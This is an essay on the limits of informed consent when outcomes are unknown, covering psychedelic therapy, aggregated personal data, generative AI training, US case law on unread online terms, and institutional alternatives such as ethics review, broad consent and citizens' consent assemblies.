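A low probability of the unknown outcome is not enough to make the offer a good one. If that outcome had only a 1 percent chance of happening, the offer would be worth 9.9 + 0.01x, which would still be a bad deal if x were −1,000.

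She also has to be able to trust the numbers. If p is the chance of the unknown outcome and the limit stays at −50, the offer is worth at least

10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p,

which drops below zero once p is more than one in six. So if the true chance is 20 percent, and whoever made the offer told her 10, the offer may be worth as little as −2. The guarantee could fail as well. Suppose it holds in four bad outcomes out of five, and in the other one she loses 1,000. The average bad outcome is then −240, and the offer is worth 9 − 24 = −15. A guarantee that usually holds can be worse than useless if it persuades her to accept.

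Some losses are easier to limit than others. A company can refund money and an insurer can pay for repairs, but nobody can give a patient back her old personality. Paul's difficulty also applies here, because the −50 depends on someone's values, and the patient may not share them afterwards. A guarantee is probably most useful when it rules out outcomes she would think terrible both before and after, such as paralysis or bankruptcy.

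Villiger reasons in a similar way about psychedelic therapy, with clinical evidence in place of a guarantee. He says a patient needs a rough idea of how likely the treatment is to improve her life, how likely it is to make it worse, and by how much in each case. She doesn't need to imagine the drug's effects. (Paul accepts some reasoning of this sort. People can refuse heroin without trying it, because the evidence about what it does is clear enough.)

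The choice also depends on how bad the person's life already is. If the person in the example valued her present life at −20, she would do better to accept as long as x was above −290. Villiger contrasts a severely depressed patient with a blind saxophonist from Paul's book, who is considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist has built a life he likes around sound and touch, and sight might improve or ruin that life. The depressed patient wants to escape her present life, and a personal change is part of what she is hoping for.

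For such patients the evidence looks good. Villiger cites an analysis in which 57 percent of patients responded and 45 percent went into remission. Negative symptoms after a session affected 0.9 percent of participants at each of two research centres, and a review of 43 studies found no serious long-term harm directly attributable to the drugs. But the trials were small and closely supervised, and they excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. Even if 300 people take a drug without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, and by the calculation above, a 1 percent chance can matter.

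Jacobs's figures are less reassuring. He mentions suicidal behaviour in three participants in one trial for treatment-resistant depression, as well as the 5 percent whose values changed for the worse. Part of the difference may come from what researchers count as harm. A person can dislike how her values have changed without having any symptoms, so she might not appear in a list of adverse events.

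Villiger admits that his argument is weaker for smokers, who mostly do not find their lives unbearable. If quitting turned out to be one of the treatment's least important effects, they probably had little idea what the treatment would mean for them. He suggests that they try other methods first. His disagreement with Jacobs has practical consequences here, because on Villiger's account some patients can give informed consent to a drug and others can't.

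### Outcomes a person has no concept of

Agreeing to take a risk can be sensible without amounting to consent to whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of consent requires a description of the act, and someone who lacks the concept of an outcome has no description of it to agree to. A woman who put her holiday photographs on a public website in 2003 knew that strangers might look at them. She probably had no notion of a program that could identify her in the street from a snapshot, so it is hard to see how she could have consented to one.

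Hodges argues in *Consent and Concepts* (2020) that people consent to one thing rather than certain alternatives, just as "John prefers Thai food" is incomplete until one knows what he prefers it to. A patient might consent to taking psilocybin rather than staying depressed, but not to taking it rather than an ordinary antidepressant that nobody mentioned to her.

The alternatives depend partly on the conversation and its setting, not only on what the speaker has in mind. Hodges accepts that, on this view, a person might consent to something without knowing what she has consented to, and might even believe that she has not consented to it. Hodges expects some readers to find this insufferable. One way to avoid it is to say that she has not consented at all when her intention does not match the context.

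Hodges borrows this model from work on explanation, where the concepts people are using help determine which alternatives count. If the same is true of consent, a later invention should not expand what someone has already agreed to. The woman with the holiday photographs chose between letting people look at them and keeping them private. Identifying her face among millions was not one of the alternatives, so a company that wants to do that would have to ask her again.

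Openly admitting that the outcome is unknown helps less here than it did with Villiger's patient, who at least knew that the outcome would come from taking a drug, in a clinic, on a particular day. "We may use your photographs in ways nobody has thought of yet" is an honest warning, but it describes no particular use. A "yes" to unspecified future uses has the same weakness as Cameron's "yes" to a surprise, which did not cover a punch.

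### Harms that build up across many agreements

In medicine, the unknown outcome usually follows from one large decision, whereas with personal data it can follow from thousands of small ones. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that even a rational person who had read everything could not manage these decisions well.

Suppose a woman reveals a harmless fact, and later another one. A company combines them and infers a third fact, which she would never have revealed and did not know anyone could infer. Now suppose she has revealed 50,000 facts over ten years without harm. The 50,001st seems just as harmless, but a new algorithm combines it with things she disclosed long ago, and the result hurts her. Solove notes that the result could also have helped her, or society, by revealing that she was at risk of a deadly infection. When she disclosed each fact,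 she could not have known whether it would lead to harm or benefit.

No notice could list every inference that might be drawn from a large set of facts. Fifty thousand facts make about 1.25 billion pairs, and one more fact adds another 50,000 pairs. Most pairs reveal nothing, but nobody can check them all, and an inference may depend on twenty facts and a method that nobody has invented yet.

Someone who judges each request separately can also go wrong without making a mistake about any single fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each disclosure reveals one fact and brings her a benefit of 1, while every pair of disclosed facts carries an expected harm of 0.001. Her tenth disclosure creates nine new pairs and adds only 0.009 in expected harm. Her 1,001st creates 1,000 new pairs, and the added harm equals the benefit. Every later disclosure makes her worse off, and by the 2,001st the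 total harm equals the total benefit. To stop in time, she would have to know the expected harm from each pair and count her disclosures across every company she deals with.

Solove compares privacy harms to bee stings, because one sting is a nuisance but a thousand can kill. He concludes that people cannot manage such harms "in a series of isolated transactions", which is how they have to decide when each privacy notice is presented separately.

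*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a well-known case in which the American retailer Target looked for shoppers who might be pregnant by analysing purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving advertisements for baby goods, and then found out that she was pregnant. Few shoppers would think of a trivial purchase like cotton balls as medical information. Privacy Law Salon (2026), in slides on AI and privacy law, calls privacy consent "a fiction", partly because AI is too complicated for people to judge how it will affect their privacy.

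### Three difficulties with generative AI

Pistilli and Trevelin, of the AI company Hugging Face, find three further difficulties when people agree to let companies train generative AI on their data. Generative AI produces new text, images or speech, so the outcome includes things that do not exist when the person agrees.

Pistilli and Trevelin call one difficulty the scope problem. A voice actor might let a company use her recordings in a system that narrates audiobooks. The same system could make her voice deliver hate speech or endorse a politician, and nobody could list every sentence it might produce. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible, which seems too strong. Someone who lends a car cannot list every street it will go down either, and the actor could permit only audiobooks without foreseeing each sentence. The problem is much worse if the terms allow any use at all,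 or if the company cannot control what its customers do with her voice. Many people never get to agree to anything. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, collected billions of photographs from the web without asking the people in them.

Their temporality problem is that people cannot easily take such consent back. Once a company has trained a model on the actor's recordings, deleting them does not remove their influence, which is spread across the numbers that determine the model's output. The company would have to retrain the model without them. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", and one method divides the training data into portions so that a deletion affects only some of them. But unlearning does not recall audio that people have already copied or that other companies have used to train their own models. This matters for someone who couldn't foresee the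 outcome, because withdrawing consent would otherwise be her most obvious way to limit the damage.

Some writers use the term "autonomy trap" for a free choice that can leave a person with fewer choices later. A customer who shares her financial history may help a lender build a system that classes her as a bad risk and leads to her being refused a loan or a flat. Losing later choices is not by itself an objection to consent, since a mortgage also narrows a person's future and most people think it binding. But the borrower knows that she could lose her house, while the customer who shares her data doesn't know which options she is giving up.

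A limit on losses could help with these problems. A company might promise to use the recordings only for audiobooks, or to delete location records after a year and never sell them to insurers or lenders. A user could then reasonably accept without knowing everything an algorithm might infer, provided the company kept its word. But each company can promise only for itself. If each of the 1,462 websites in McDonald and Cranor's estimate kept a user's loss below one unit, she could still lose almost 1,462 units in a year, and the companies' promises might not cover the harm from combining their records. To protect her, a limit would have to cover all the websites together, which she cannot arrange by agreeing to each site's terms separately.

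## Why courts bind people to terms they have not read

If a user of the weather app sued over the sale of her location records, an American judge would be more likely to ask about the position and colour of the on-screen notice than about what she understood when she tapped "I agree". Medical ethicists argue about how much a person must understand for her consent to be valid, but in contract law she can take on obligations she knows nothing about.

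### Outward signs and the duty to read

American courts have followed the objective theory of contract since the late nineteenth century. Under this theory, a person agrees if her words and actions would look like agreement to a reasonable person on the other side, whatever she privately thought. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a contract depends on agreement between two sets of "external signs", not between two minds with one intention.

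The theory does not always favour the stronger party. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.*, a Missouri case from 1907, an employee whose contract had expired told the company's president that he would leave unless he got another year. By the employee's account, the president told him he was all right and to get his men out. The company later dismissed him, and the president denied renewing the contract. The appeals court held that the president's private intention didn't matter if a reasonable person would have taken his answer as a yes.

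Judges cannot know what a person was thinking when she agreed to a contract, and a person who wants to escape one has an incentive to misremember. Suppose a customer signs up for a year of phone service at a fixed price. If she could cancel by proving that she had never read the terms, she could hold the company to the deal when prices rose and cancel when they fell. Customers who had read the terms would be worse off than those who had not, because they could not cancel this way.

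Courts apply the same idea to documents through the "duty to read". Someone who signs a document after a chance to read it agrees to all of it, unless the other party deceived her. If she doesn't read it, she cannot use her ignorance as a defence, but nobody can sue her for not reading, so this isn't a duty in the ordinary sense. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz compare the rule to assumption of risk in accident law: a buyer who could have read the terms and didn't takes the risk that they are bad. According to *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019), American courts routinely apply the rule to consumer contracts, including online ones, although some prominent law professors and the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court don't read theirs.

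Enforcing unread terms also helps keep prices down. A company with ten million customers cannot negotiate with each of them, and it has to know roughly what it owes them all to set a price. If a limit on its liability held only against customers who had understood it, the company would have to charge as if the limit might fail against anyone.

### What an unread form can cover

These are good reasons to enforce forms, but they would be equally good if nobody consented to the terms at all. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar of the mid-twentieth century, tried to explain what the customer does agree to. In a passage that Ayres and Schwartz quote, he concedes that there is "no assent at all" to a form's specific clauses. The customer agrees to the few terms she bargained over (the "dickered" terms) and to the broad type of transaction. She also gives "blanket assent" to the rest of the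 form, so long as it is not unreasonable or indecent and doesn't undercut the terms she bargained over.

Someone who buys a refrigerator, for instance, settles the model, the price and perhaps the delivery date. Her blanket assent would cover a clause about how to claim on the warranty, but not one that let the shop deliver a smaller model. This limit is close to the one in Dougherty's argument about surprises, since someone who accepts unread terms agrees to the sorts of thing she would have had in mind.

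Llewellyn's test is harder to apply to a free app because its users bargain over almost nothing. The weather app's user wanted a forecast for her location and got one. Selling her location records doesn't affect the forecast, so a judge would have to decide whether the sale is "unreasonable or indecent" with little else to guide the decision.

The contract theorist Randy Barnett is more sympathetic to form contracts. In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), he attributes much of the hostility to them to the idea that a contract is a promise, since it seems odd to promise something one has never heard of. He thinks a contract rests instead on a person showing that she intends to be legally bound, which she can do without knowing the details. He compares this to asking a friend to write down a request and seal it in an envelope, and promising to do whatever it says. The promise is real even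 though the person making it doesn't know what the request is, but it has limits, so presumably it would not oblige her to rob a bank.

Barnett also defends *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a Supreme Court decision that many scholars dislike. Eulala Shute, a passenger from Washington State, slipped on a deck mat off the coast of Mexico. Her ticket required passengers to sue in Florida, and the Court enforced that clause. The justices reasoned that without it a cruise line could face lawsuits in all the many places its passengers come from, and that passengers get some of the savings from the clause through lower fares.

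The envelope analogy shows that a person can bind herself to unknown terms, but it is less help in deciding how far an ordinary customer has done so. People make open-ended promises to friends because they trust them not to abuse the favour, whereas a company's lawyers write whatever terms suit the company. Limits on what a customer can be bound to therefore matter much more than limits on promises between friends. *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts* (Ching, 2024) describes a range of scholarly views, from consent to "everything but the radically unexpected" to consent only to what the parties specifically negotiated. Ching's own view is that customers consent to pay the market price.

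Wayne Barnes thinks scholars ask too much of consent. In *Defending Form Contract Consent*, he argues that a customer who signs a form without reading it has made a reasonable choice both to sign and not to read, and that this is enough to respect her autonomy. He compares this to medicine, where others have reached a similar conclusion about patients. He also points out that courts once enforced sealed contracts against people who could not read them, and that consumers today believe a signature or a click binds them to everything in the form. He would have legislatures regulate any unfair terms.

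His point about choice is persuasive when customers know roughly what such forms contain. The point about consumers' beliefs is weaker, because people may believe that a click binds them only because courts have always said so. That belief could even harm a customer who puts up with a clause that a court would have struck down. A customer may also know that she is bound without knowing what she has agreed to.

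### Rights removed by form

In *Boilerplate* (2013), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin makes two charges against mass-market forms, which Kim (2014) discusses in a review titled *Boilerplate and Consent*. Radin calls the first "normative degradation". If lawyers describe a click on an unread page as consent, the word comes to cover people losing rights they never decided to give up. The second, "democratic degradation", is that companies can override rights granted by legislatures using terms their customers never voted on. For example, a legislature may give every consumer the right to sue in court, but a company can take that right away from millions of customers with one paragraph in a form.

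Radin also argues that the objective theory doesn't make sense between consumers and the lawyers who draft boilerplate, because they lack the shared conventions that let traders in the same business tell what each other's signatures mean. Her claim seems too sweeping, since nearly everyone knows that clicking "I agree" has some legal effect. But a seller who knows how few customers read the terms cannot reasonably take the click as a sign that the customer accepts a surprising term.

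Under section 211(3) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law, a term in a standard form is not part of the agreement if the company has reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed had she known the term was there. Barnes, who defends form contracts, supported this rule in a 2007 *Washington Law Review* article as an application of the objective theory, which gives a person's signs of agreement the meaning a reasonable party would give them. He wanted courts to use the rule alongside unconscionability, the doctrine under which they refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms.

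Other reformers would make companies justify their terms. Todd Rakoff proposed that courts presume that terms the customer never noticed are unenforceable, unless the company can show that they serve a legitimate purpose. David Slawson and Arthur Leff wanted the government to review terms before companies used them, as an Israeli agency sometimes does. Ayres and Schwartz object that nobody has a well-developed theory of which terms are fair, so neither side would know in advance what a judge would enforce.

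They propose instead that large sellers regularly survey customers about what they think the contract provides. A term at least as good as the median customer expected would be enforceable even if it appeared only in the fine print. Sellers would have to warn customers about terms that were worse than expected, in a box with a standard government border. The box would list the worst surprises first and could not include terms customers already expected.

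Ayres and Schwartz argue that competition corrects customers' mistakes about terms only when customers think the terms are worse than they are. Those customers may not buy, so the seller has a reason to correct them. Customers who think the terms are better than they are buy anyway, perhaps more than they should, and the seller gains by keeping quiet. In Ayres and Schwartz's survey of 242 Facebook users, for example, people were too optimistic about the privacy of their "public" posts.

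An advantage of the proposal is that it asks people to read only the few lines that would surprise them. Even that may not help much, since the box of unexpected practices in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment did not leave readers better informed. Because the proposal relies on the median user's expectations, if 60 percent of users expect an app to sell their data, the company can also bind the other 40 percent without a warning. And as more apps sell data, more people will expect it, so companies could make a bad term enforceable by using it until most users expect it.

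### Where American courts draw the line

No US court has adopted the survey. California courts, and federal courts applying California law, use a two-part test for online terms when the user did not actually know of them. The company must show that it gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that the user then did something that unambiguously signalled agreement. Notice is conspicuous if a reasonably careful user would have seen it and known to look further, even if the actual user did not look.

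In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test strictly in two binding precedents, *Chabolla v. ClassPass* and *Godun v. JustAnswer*. Many disputes since then concern the notice beside a sign-up button, which courts call a "sign-in wrap". Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, writes in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* that the two rulings seemed to ensure that the usual sign-in wraps would fail. Yet in *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, a later lawsuit against the same company, a federal trial judge in California sent the customer to arbitration.

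The Ninth Circuit's 2026 rulings on emailed terms are even harder to reconcile. In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc.* (2026), women who said that stalkers had followed them with Tile's tracking devices sued the company. Two of them had Tile accounts. In October 2023, Tile had emailed its users a link to new terms and said that anyone who used its apps from 26 November would be agreeing to them. One of the two, Melissa Broad, found the email in her spam folder when she looked for it the following January. The other, who sued as Jane Doe, said she never knew of it. Both later opened the app, Doe to search for a tracker that she believed her stalker was using.

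The judges held in March 2026 that both women had agreed. They reasoned that the users had given Tile their email addresses and should have expected updates there, and that the message was clear and had an obvious link. They counted it against Tile that it could have done more, such as showing a pop-up in the app, but the first two considerations outweighed this. They considered Broad's "unexpressed intentions or understandings" irrelevant. In its earlier terms, Tile had promised not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section unless users expressly agreed, but the judges treated opening the app as express agreement because the email had described it that way.

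The new terms also left an arbitrator to decide whether a dispute belonged in arbitration. The trial judge had found the older arbitration clause unconscionable to the extent that it covered what other people did with Tile's trackers. The appeals court did not decide whether the trial judge was right, because the women had "agreed" to the new terms.

In *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, Goldman calls the court's weighing of three factors "novel (and dubious)". He notes that the judges never asked what Tile's existing terms said about amendments, or what happens when an email never arrives, and he raises the problem of emails that land in spam folders. The judges did say that a mass email will not always be sufficient notice.

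Five months later, different Ninth Circuit judges reached the opposite result in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026). Scott Rickes was suing his employer for age discrimination. In 2019 the company had sent four messages about an arbitration agreement to his work address, and it argued that he had accepted the agreement by staying in his job and not opting out within 45 days. Its records did not show that he had opened any of the messages. The judges held that silence alone is not assent, and that continuing to work did not amount to assent either.

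One can distinguish the cases because Doe and Broad used an app after Tile had said that using it would count as agreement, while Rickes only kept coming to work. But people go to work for reasons unrelated to an unopened email, and Doe also had an unrelated reason for opening the app. The *Rickes* opinion does not mention *Ireland-Gordy*. The court designated both opinions non-precedential, so later judges need not follow either.

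Courts have drawn finer distinctions about sign-up screens. In the Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc.* (2026), also non-precedential, two customers had bought home security equipment on a page with a small grey notice some way below the "Place order" button. The company had put a warning about saved credit cards just above in larger, darker type, so it evidently knew how to make text noticeable. The court found that the page created no agreement. It reached the same conclusion about two later forms, where the notice referred to "submitting this number" but the button was labelled "Next". However, one of the men had filled in another form that both sides accepted as binding, so the court sent all his claims to arbitration.

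Two federal trial judges in California have found that the sign-up page for Grok, xAI's chatbot, did not give users adequate notice of its terms. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, decided in August 2026, a user claimed that xAI had disclosed his private conversations, and the company wanted to move the case to Texas under its terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes a page with four sign-up buttons on a black background, followed by a line for people who already had an account, empty space and, at the very bottom, a grey sentence about the terms. The judge, Beth Labson Freeman, thought a new user would stop reading at the line for existing customers. She also found the notice on the chat screen inadequate, because it was at the bottom of the page and the query box was near the top.

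The judge accepted that someone who opened an optional account and used it for months should have expected some terms to apply, but found that this was not enough to bind him without a notice he was likely to see. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, thinks the defects would have been trivial to fix, for instance by putting the notice above the buttons or requiring a second click.

In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, decided that October, customers said the company had tricked them into Grok subscriptions that renewed automatically. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, reports that the court refused to order arbitration on much the same grounds. A week earlier, a federal court in New York had held a user, who was representing himself, to the terms of Musk's social network X, partly because he had clicked "Got it" on a pop-up about an update. Goldman doubts that "Got it" means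 "I accept". This ruling and the two Grok decisions came from trial courts, so they do not bind other judges.

A company with a brighter link may need little else. The National Law Review describes a case that the property website Redfin won with a bold blue link under a "Continue" button. The customer complained that Redfin had produced no log of his clicks, and the court held that it didn't have to. Even a ticked box can fail to bind people for other reasons. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), which Goldman also describes, tenants had to tick one before paying their rent online. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the eastern United States, still refused to order arbitration. The majority held that a promise doesn't count if one side can cancel it at will, and the company could change the terms whenever it liked without telling anyone.

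Goldman told KQED, a California public broadcaster, that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms. A lawyer can use these cases to give a company reasonable advice, mostly about fonts, buttons and pop-ups.

### Privacy notices

It is also unclear whether the privacy notice is part of the weather app user's contract. In *Privacy as Contract?*, Hartzog and Solove (2026) find that such notices are in a "weird twilight" between a description of what a company does and a binding agreement. The cases are few and inconsistent, but as far as they can tell, courts generally won't enforce a privacy notice as a contract unless the company has incorporated it into its terms of use, as most companies now do.

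Privacy notices have their own page largely by historical accident. Early online shops posted them there to reassure nervous customers, and they stayed. Research at the time found that people took the words "privacy policy" to mean that a company would keep their information private, regardless of the policy's terms.

If notices were contracts, users could sue a company that broke its word, but Hartzog and Solove think they would lose more than they gained. They argue that contract law pays too little attention to unequal power and to harms that fall on groups, and that it relies on "bogus conceptions of consent". If the weather app's notice became a contract, for example, the user could enforce its promise to delete her records after a year, but the company could use the duty to read to hold her to the paragraph that allows the sale. She would not be completely protected if the notice were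 not a contract, either. The company can argue that she gave permission for the sale even if she took on no obligation, and a judge would then have to decide what her tap permitted.

### Who bears the risk of an unread term

Someone has to bear the loss when a customer discovers a clause she didn't know about, and the duty to read usually puts it on her. That makes sense where reading takes her little effort and the company cannot tell what she has missed. Online, reading often takes a lot of effort, and the company can often tell what customers have missed. If a million customers each spent ten minutes on the terms, they would spend about 167,000 hours in total, while a designer could move the one important sentence next to the "I agree" button in an afternoon.

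Judges partly accept this. The Ninth Circuit said in Tile's case that courts focus on the company because it has complete control over how it presents its terms. But courts mostly require the company to make the notice visible. Once it has, the customer bears the risk of nearly all the linked terms, except those so unfair that a court would refuse to enforce them.

This is a workable way to divide risk between strangers, which companies and customers both need, but it isn't evidence that anyone made an informed choice. By their own accounts, neither Doe nor Rickes had read the terms emailed to them, yet the court bound only her. If xAI moves its grey sentence up the page and adds a box to tick, courts will probably hold future users to the Texas clause, even though those users may know no more about it than Skaggs did.

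## Limiting what uninformed consent can authorise

Courts tend to treat agreement to online terms as all or nothing, depending on how visible the notice is. The law could instead accept a user's click but let it authorise much less. Pozen and Levinson (2026) distinguish legal strategies that shore up consent from those that accommodate its failure. Plainer forms and brighter buttons are examples of the first. Reformers who favour the second assume that most people will never understand what they accept, and look for other ways to protect them.

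### A weak licence

Solove expects privacy consent to remain mostly a fiction however companies ask for it, and he thinks a more convincing fiction can be worse. A company with a recorded "yes" to tracking, from someone who only wanted the banner to go away, may feel entitled to do more with her data than one relying on a notice of doubtful force. Under his proposal, murky consent, companies could still collect data on the strength of a doubtful agreement. But it would give them only a limited licence, subject to four duties:

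1. Obtaining consent appropriately: the method must match the risk. A posted notice might do for low-risk uses, but riskier ones would need an active "yes", and the riskiest would need warnings and delays that stop people from making snap decisions.
2. Respecting reasonable expectations: consent does not cover a use that people would not reasonably expect, even if the notice mentions it.
3. Loyalty: the company must put people's interests ahead of its own.
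4. Avoiding unreasonable risk: consent is invalid if the use creates an unreasonable risk of harm to the person or to society.

The weather app's company could use a customer's location for the forecast. It probably couldn't sell her location records, because few people expect a weather app to do that and the sale serves the company. Adding a paragraph to the notice or a box to tick would not change this. Solove's own example is a company that inserts a line about training AI on its users' data.

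The duties compensate for users' lack of understanding by holding companies to what people would agree to if they could consent meaningfully. This takes away some freedom, since a user willing to sell her location for a discount might find that no company dares to offer one. Solove would let companies seek actual consent to unexpected uses, but he expects it to be hard to get.

The second duty shares a weakness with Ayres and Schwartz's survey of what customers expect, in that a practice may become acceptable by becoming common. Solove partly avoids this by asking what people could reasonably expect rather than what they do expect. But he bases reasonableness on an idealised account of common norms and practices, so what companies usually do still affects the answer.

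Loyalty is harder to apply. A strict reading might rule out most advertising in a free app, while a loose one would let the company argue that users benefit from the sale because it pays for their forecasts. Solove wants regulators to settle such questions case by case, and thinks companies should feel as if they are walking through a minefield. That may make a careless company more careful, but a large company can also pay lawyers to work out what regulators will accept, which a small competitor cannot afford.

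In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, Elvy (2024) supports much of this but thinks the first duty is too vague about which uses are high-risk. She also argues that a company relying on consent should obtain it properly whatever the risk. Solove doubts that contract law has the answers, but Elvy finds a useful test in *Berkson v. Gogo*, a 2015 decision by a federal trial court in New York. Adapted to privacy, the test has four questions. The first two are whether the user knew that using the site would subject her to a privacy policy, and whether the design made that policy easy to find. The other two are whether the manner of agreeing, such as pressing a sign-up button, obscured important provisions, and whether the company drew her attention to anything that changed the rights she would expect to have.

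This test usefully lets a user consent to some provisions and not others, so the weather app's user might agree to the forecast without agreeing to the sale. But a company could probably pass it by putting a clear sentence about the sale beside the button, and many people would tap without reading it. Elvy accepts that consent alone cannot protect people. She points to California's privacy law, which voids contract terms that waive the rights it grants, so even a customer who has read and understood such a waiver keeps those rights.

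### Services that change after agreement

A limited licence is easiest to apply to a service that stays roughly the same. Steinberg's *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) concerns AI services that change how they work over time, so that nobody can know when they agree what the service will become. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance and concludes that informed consent to such services is impossible. But he notes that people also face radical ignorance in other settings and seem able to consent there. He argues that this is because consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if the institution around it meets conditions that protect the person's autonomy.

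Suppose a developer sells an AI system that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer, and keeps retraining it. One woman meets it in a hospital, where a dermatologist uses it, and another downloads it from an app store. Neither knows how it will work next year. The protections around them might look like this:

| Protection | Hospital | App store |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checks the system first | A regulator checks many diagnostic tools, and the hospital can test them | The store checks the app against its own rules |
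| Someone checks later changes | Major changes may need the regulator's approval | The store reviews updates, but the developer can change a model on its own servers without one |
| Someone owes the user a duty of care | The dermatologist does | The developer's terms often try to exclude one |
| She can refuse or leave | She can ask for an ordinary examination | She can delete the app, but the developer may keep her photographs |

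The hospital does better. Since 2022, American law has also let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The developer can then retrain the system within the plan, but generally needs new approval for significant changes outside it. The patient doesn't have to understand any of the changes, because the plan limits them in advance, much as a guarantee limits a loss that someone cannot imagine.

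But the patient's consent has a limited role here. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that many decisions in medicine rest on fairness and patients' welfare rather than on anyone's consent. Patients and doctors often cannot opt out of AI that runs in the background, and telling patients about it does not lower the standard of accuracy it has to meet. The patient in the example decides whether to have the examination, but other people are responsible for making sure the tool works.

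An app store could offer similar protection if it tested medical apps, reviewed changes to their models and made developers delete photographs on request. Users would have fewer apps to choose from and would wait longer for new ones. They would also have to trust the store, which earns money from many of the apps it approves. A person who cannot judge an AI system may be no better at judging the institution that checks it, and the institution's staff may also be unable to judge a system far more capable than they are.

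### Approval before anyone is asked

This approach has its longest history in medical research. Ethics committees now apply limits like those in the Nuremberg Code before researchers recruit anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that federal funding for research in the United States usually requires a committee to review the consent procedures. The committee must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. It must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits.

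A volunteer who misunderstands randomisation chooses only among studies that an ethics committee has examined and found acceptable. The committee partly makes up for his poor understanding of the risks, but it does not authorise anything on his behalf, because he can still refuse. His consent remains useful even if he understands little. Dickert, Eyal and colleagues argue in *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* that consent has functions besides respecting autonomy, and that these deserve particular attention when there are barriers to consent. For instance, researchers who have to explain a study to strangers have a reason to design one they would not be embarrassed to describe.

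The drawback is that a dying patient cannot join a trial the committee considers too dangerous, even if he fully understands the danger. Committees also review one study at a time, and under US rules they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. This makes them poorly suited to dealing with harms that build up across thousands of uses of data.

Many companies can avoid ethics review. In 2012 Facebook changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw in their news feeds, to test whether moods spread between people. The published paper treated the users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, decided that the experiment did not need approval from its ethics committee because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

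Research participants can also withdraw. Solove values this right in privacy law because it at least gives people whose consent was doubtful a way out. But it helps only people who know they can leave, and about a quarter of the trial participants in Tam and colleagues' review did not know. Nor does it help the weather app's user, who has no reason to withdraw from a sale she has never heard of. Withdrawal is also an adequate remedy only when leaving undoes most of the harm. A patient can stop taking a pill, but he cannot easily have a device removed from his brain.

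### Permission for research nobody has planned

Biobanks keep tissue and health data for decades, so they cannot describe every future study when they recruit people. Many ask for broad consent, which means participants agree once to a general kind of research, such as health research, and a committee decides which projects qualify. UK Biobank, which recruited about half a million people, works roughly this way. A participant who wants to leave can ask it to stop contacting her, stop collecting more of her health records, or stop using her data and samples in future research, but it cannot remove her data from studies already completed.

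Broad consent is more meaningful than agreeing to "any use", because the participant agrees to a particular way of deciding on later uses. It still assumes that she and the committee making those decisions have a similar idea of what she has permitted. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that it was for diabetes research, although the consent form referred more generally to behavioural and medical disorders. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled the dispute in 2010 by paying $700,000 and returning the remaining blood. A committee could have approved each of those studies as low-risk without noticing why the tribe would object.

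Dynamic consent is meant to solve this by going back to the participants. They use an online account to read about new projects, accept or refuse them, and change their preferences. This restores disclosure and lets people authorise each use, but it takes time. If a biobank approved one project every working day and each request took five minutes to consider, a participant would spend about 21 hours a year on it. Most people would presumably stop answering, and the biobank would have to decide how to interpret their silence.

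Pistilli and Trevelin ask whether AI could have a similar form of consent that changes with the system. It might work for recordings that a company has not used yet, but it would help a voice actor much less once the recordings have trained a model. A sensible compromise for biobanks is to rely on broad consent for ordinary projects and ask again about unusual ones, though someone still has to recognise that a project is unusual, which the Havasupai researchers failed to do.

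### Letting a group decide

Kyi and colleagues would move the decision away from individual users by holding consent assemblies, modelled on Ireland's citizens' assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage. A regulator or company would describe in writing what it wants to do with people's data, why, and what the effects might be. Organisers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then select about 30 to 200 of those who accepted so that the group resembled the population. They might also try to balance the group's attitudes to privacy.

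Members would hear from companies, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, then discuss the request with a neutral facilitator. Each decision would cover a purpose, such as measuring whether advertisements work, so companies would not each need their own assembly. Members could accept the request, with or without conditions, or reject it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 percent of members support. The result would become the default for everyone, though individuals could opt out.

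Nobody has run such an assembly yet. Kyi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two invented cases. In one, members let websites collect data to improve their design, but not to run experiments on users. In the other, they refuse to let a start-up train generative AI on old photographs, because the people who uploaded them could not have foreseen that use. Neither case is evidence that real members would decide this way.

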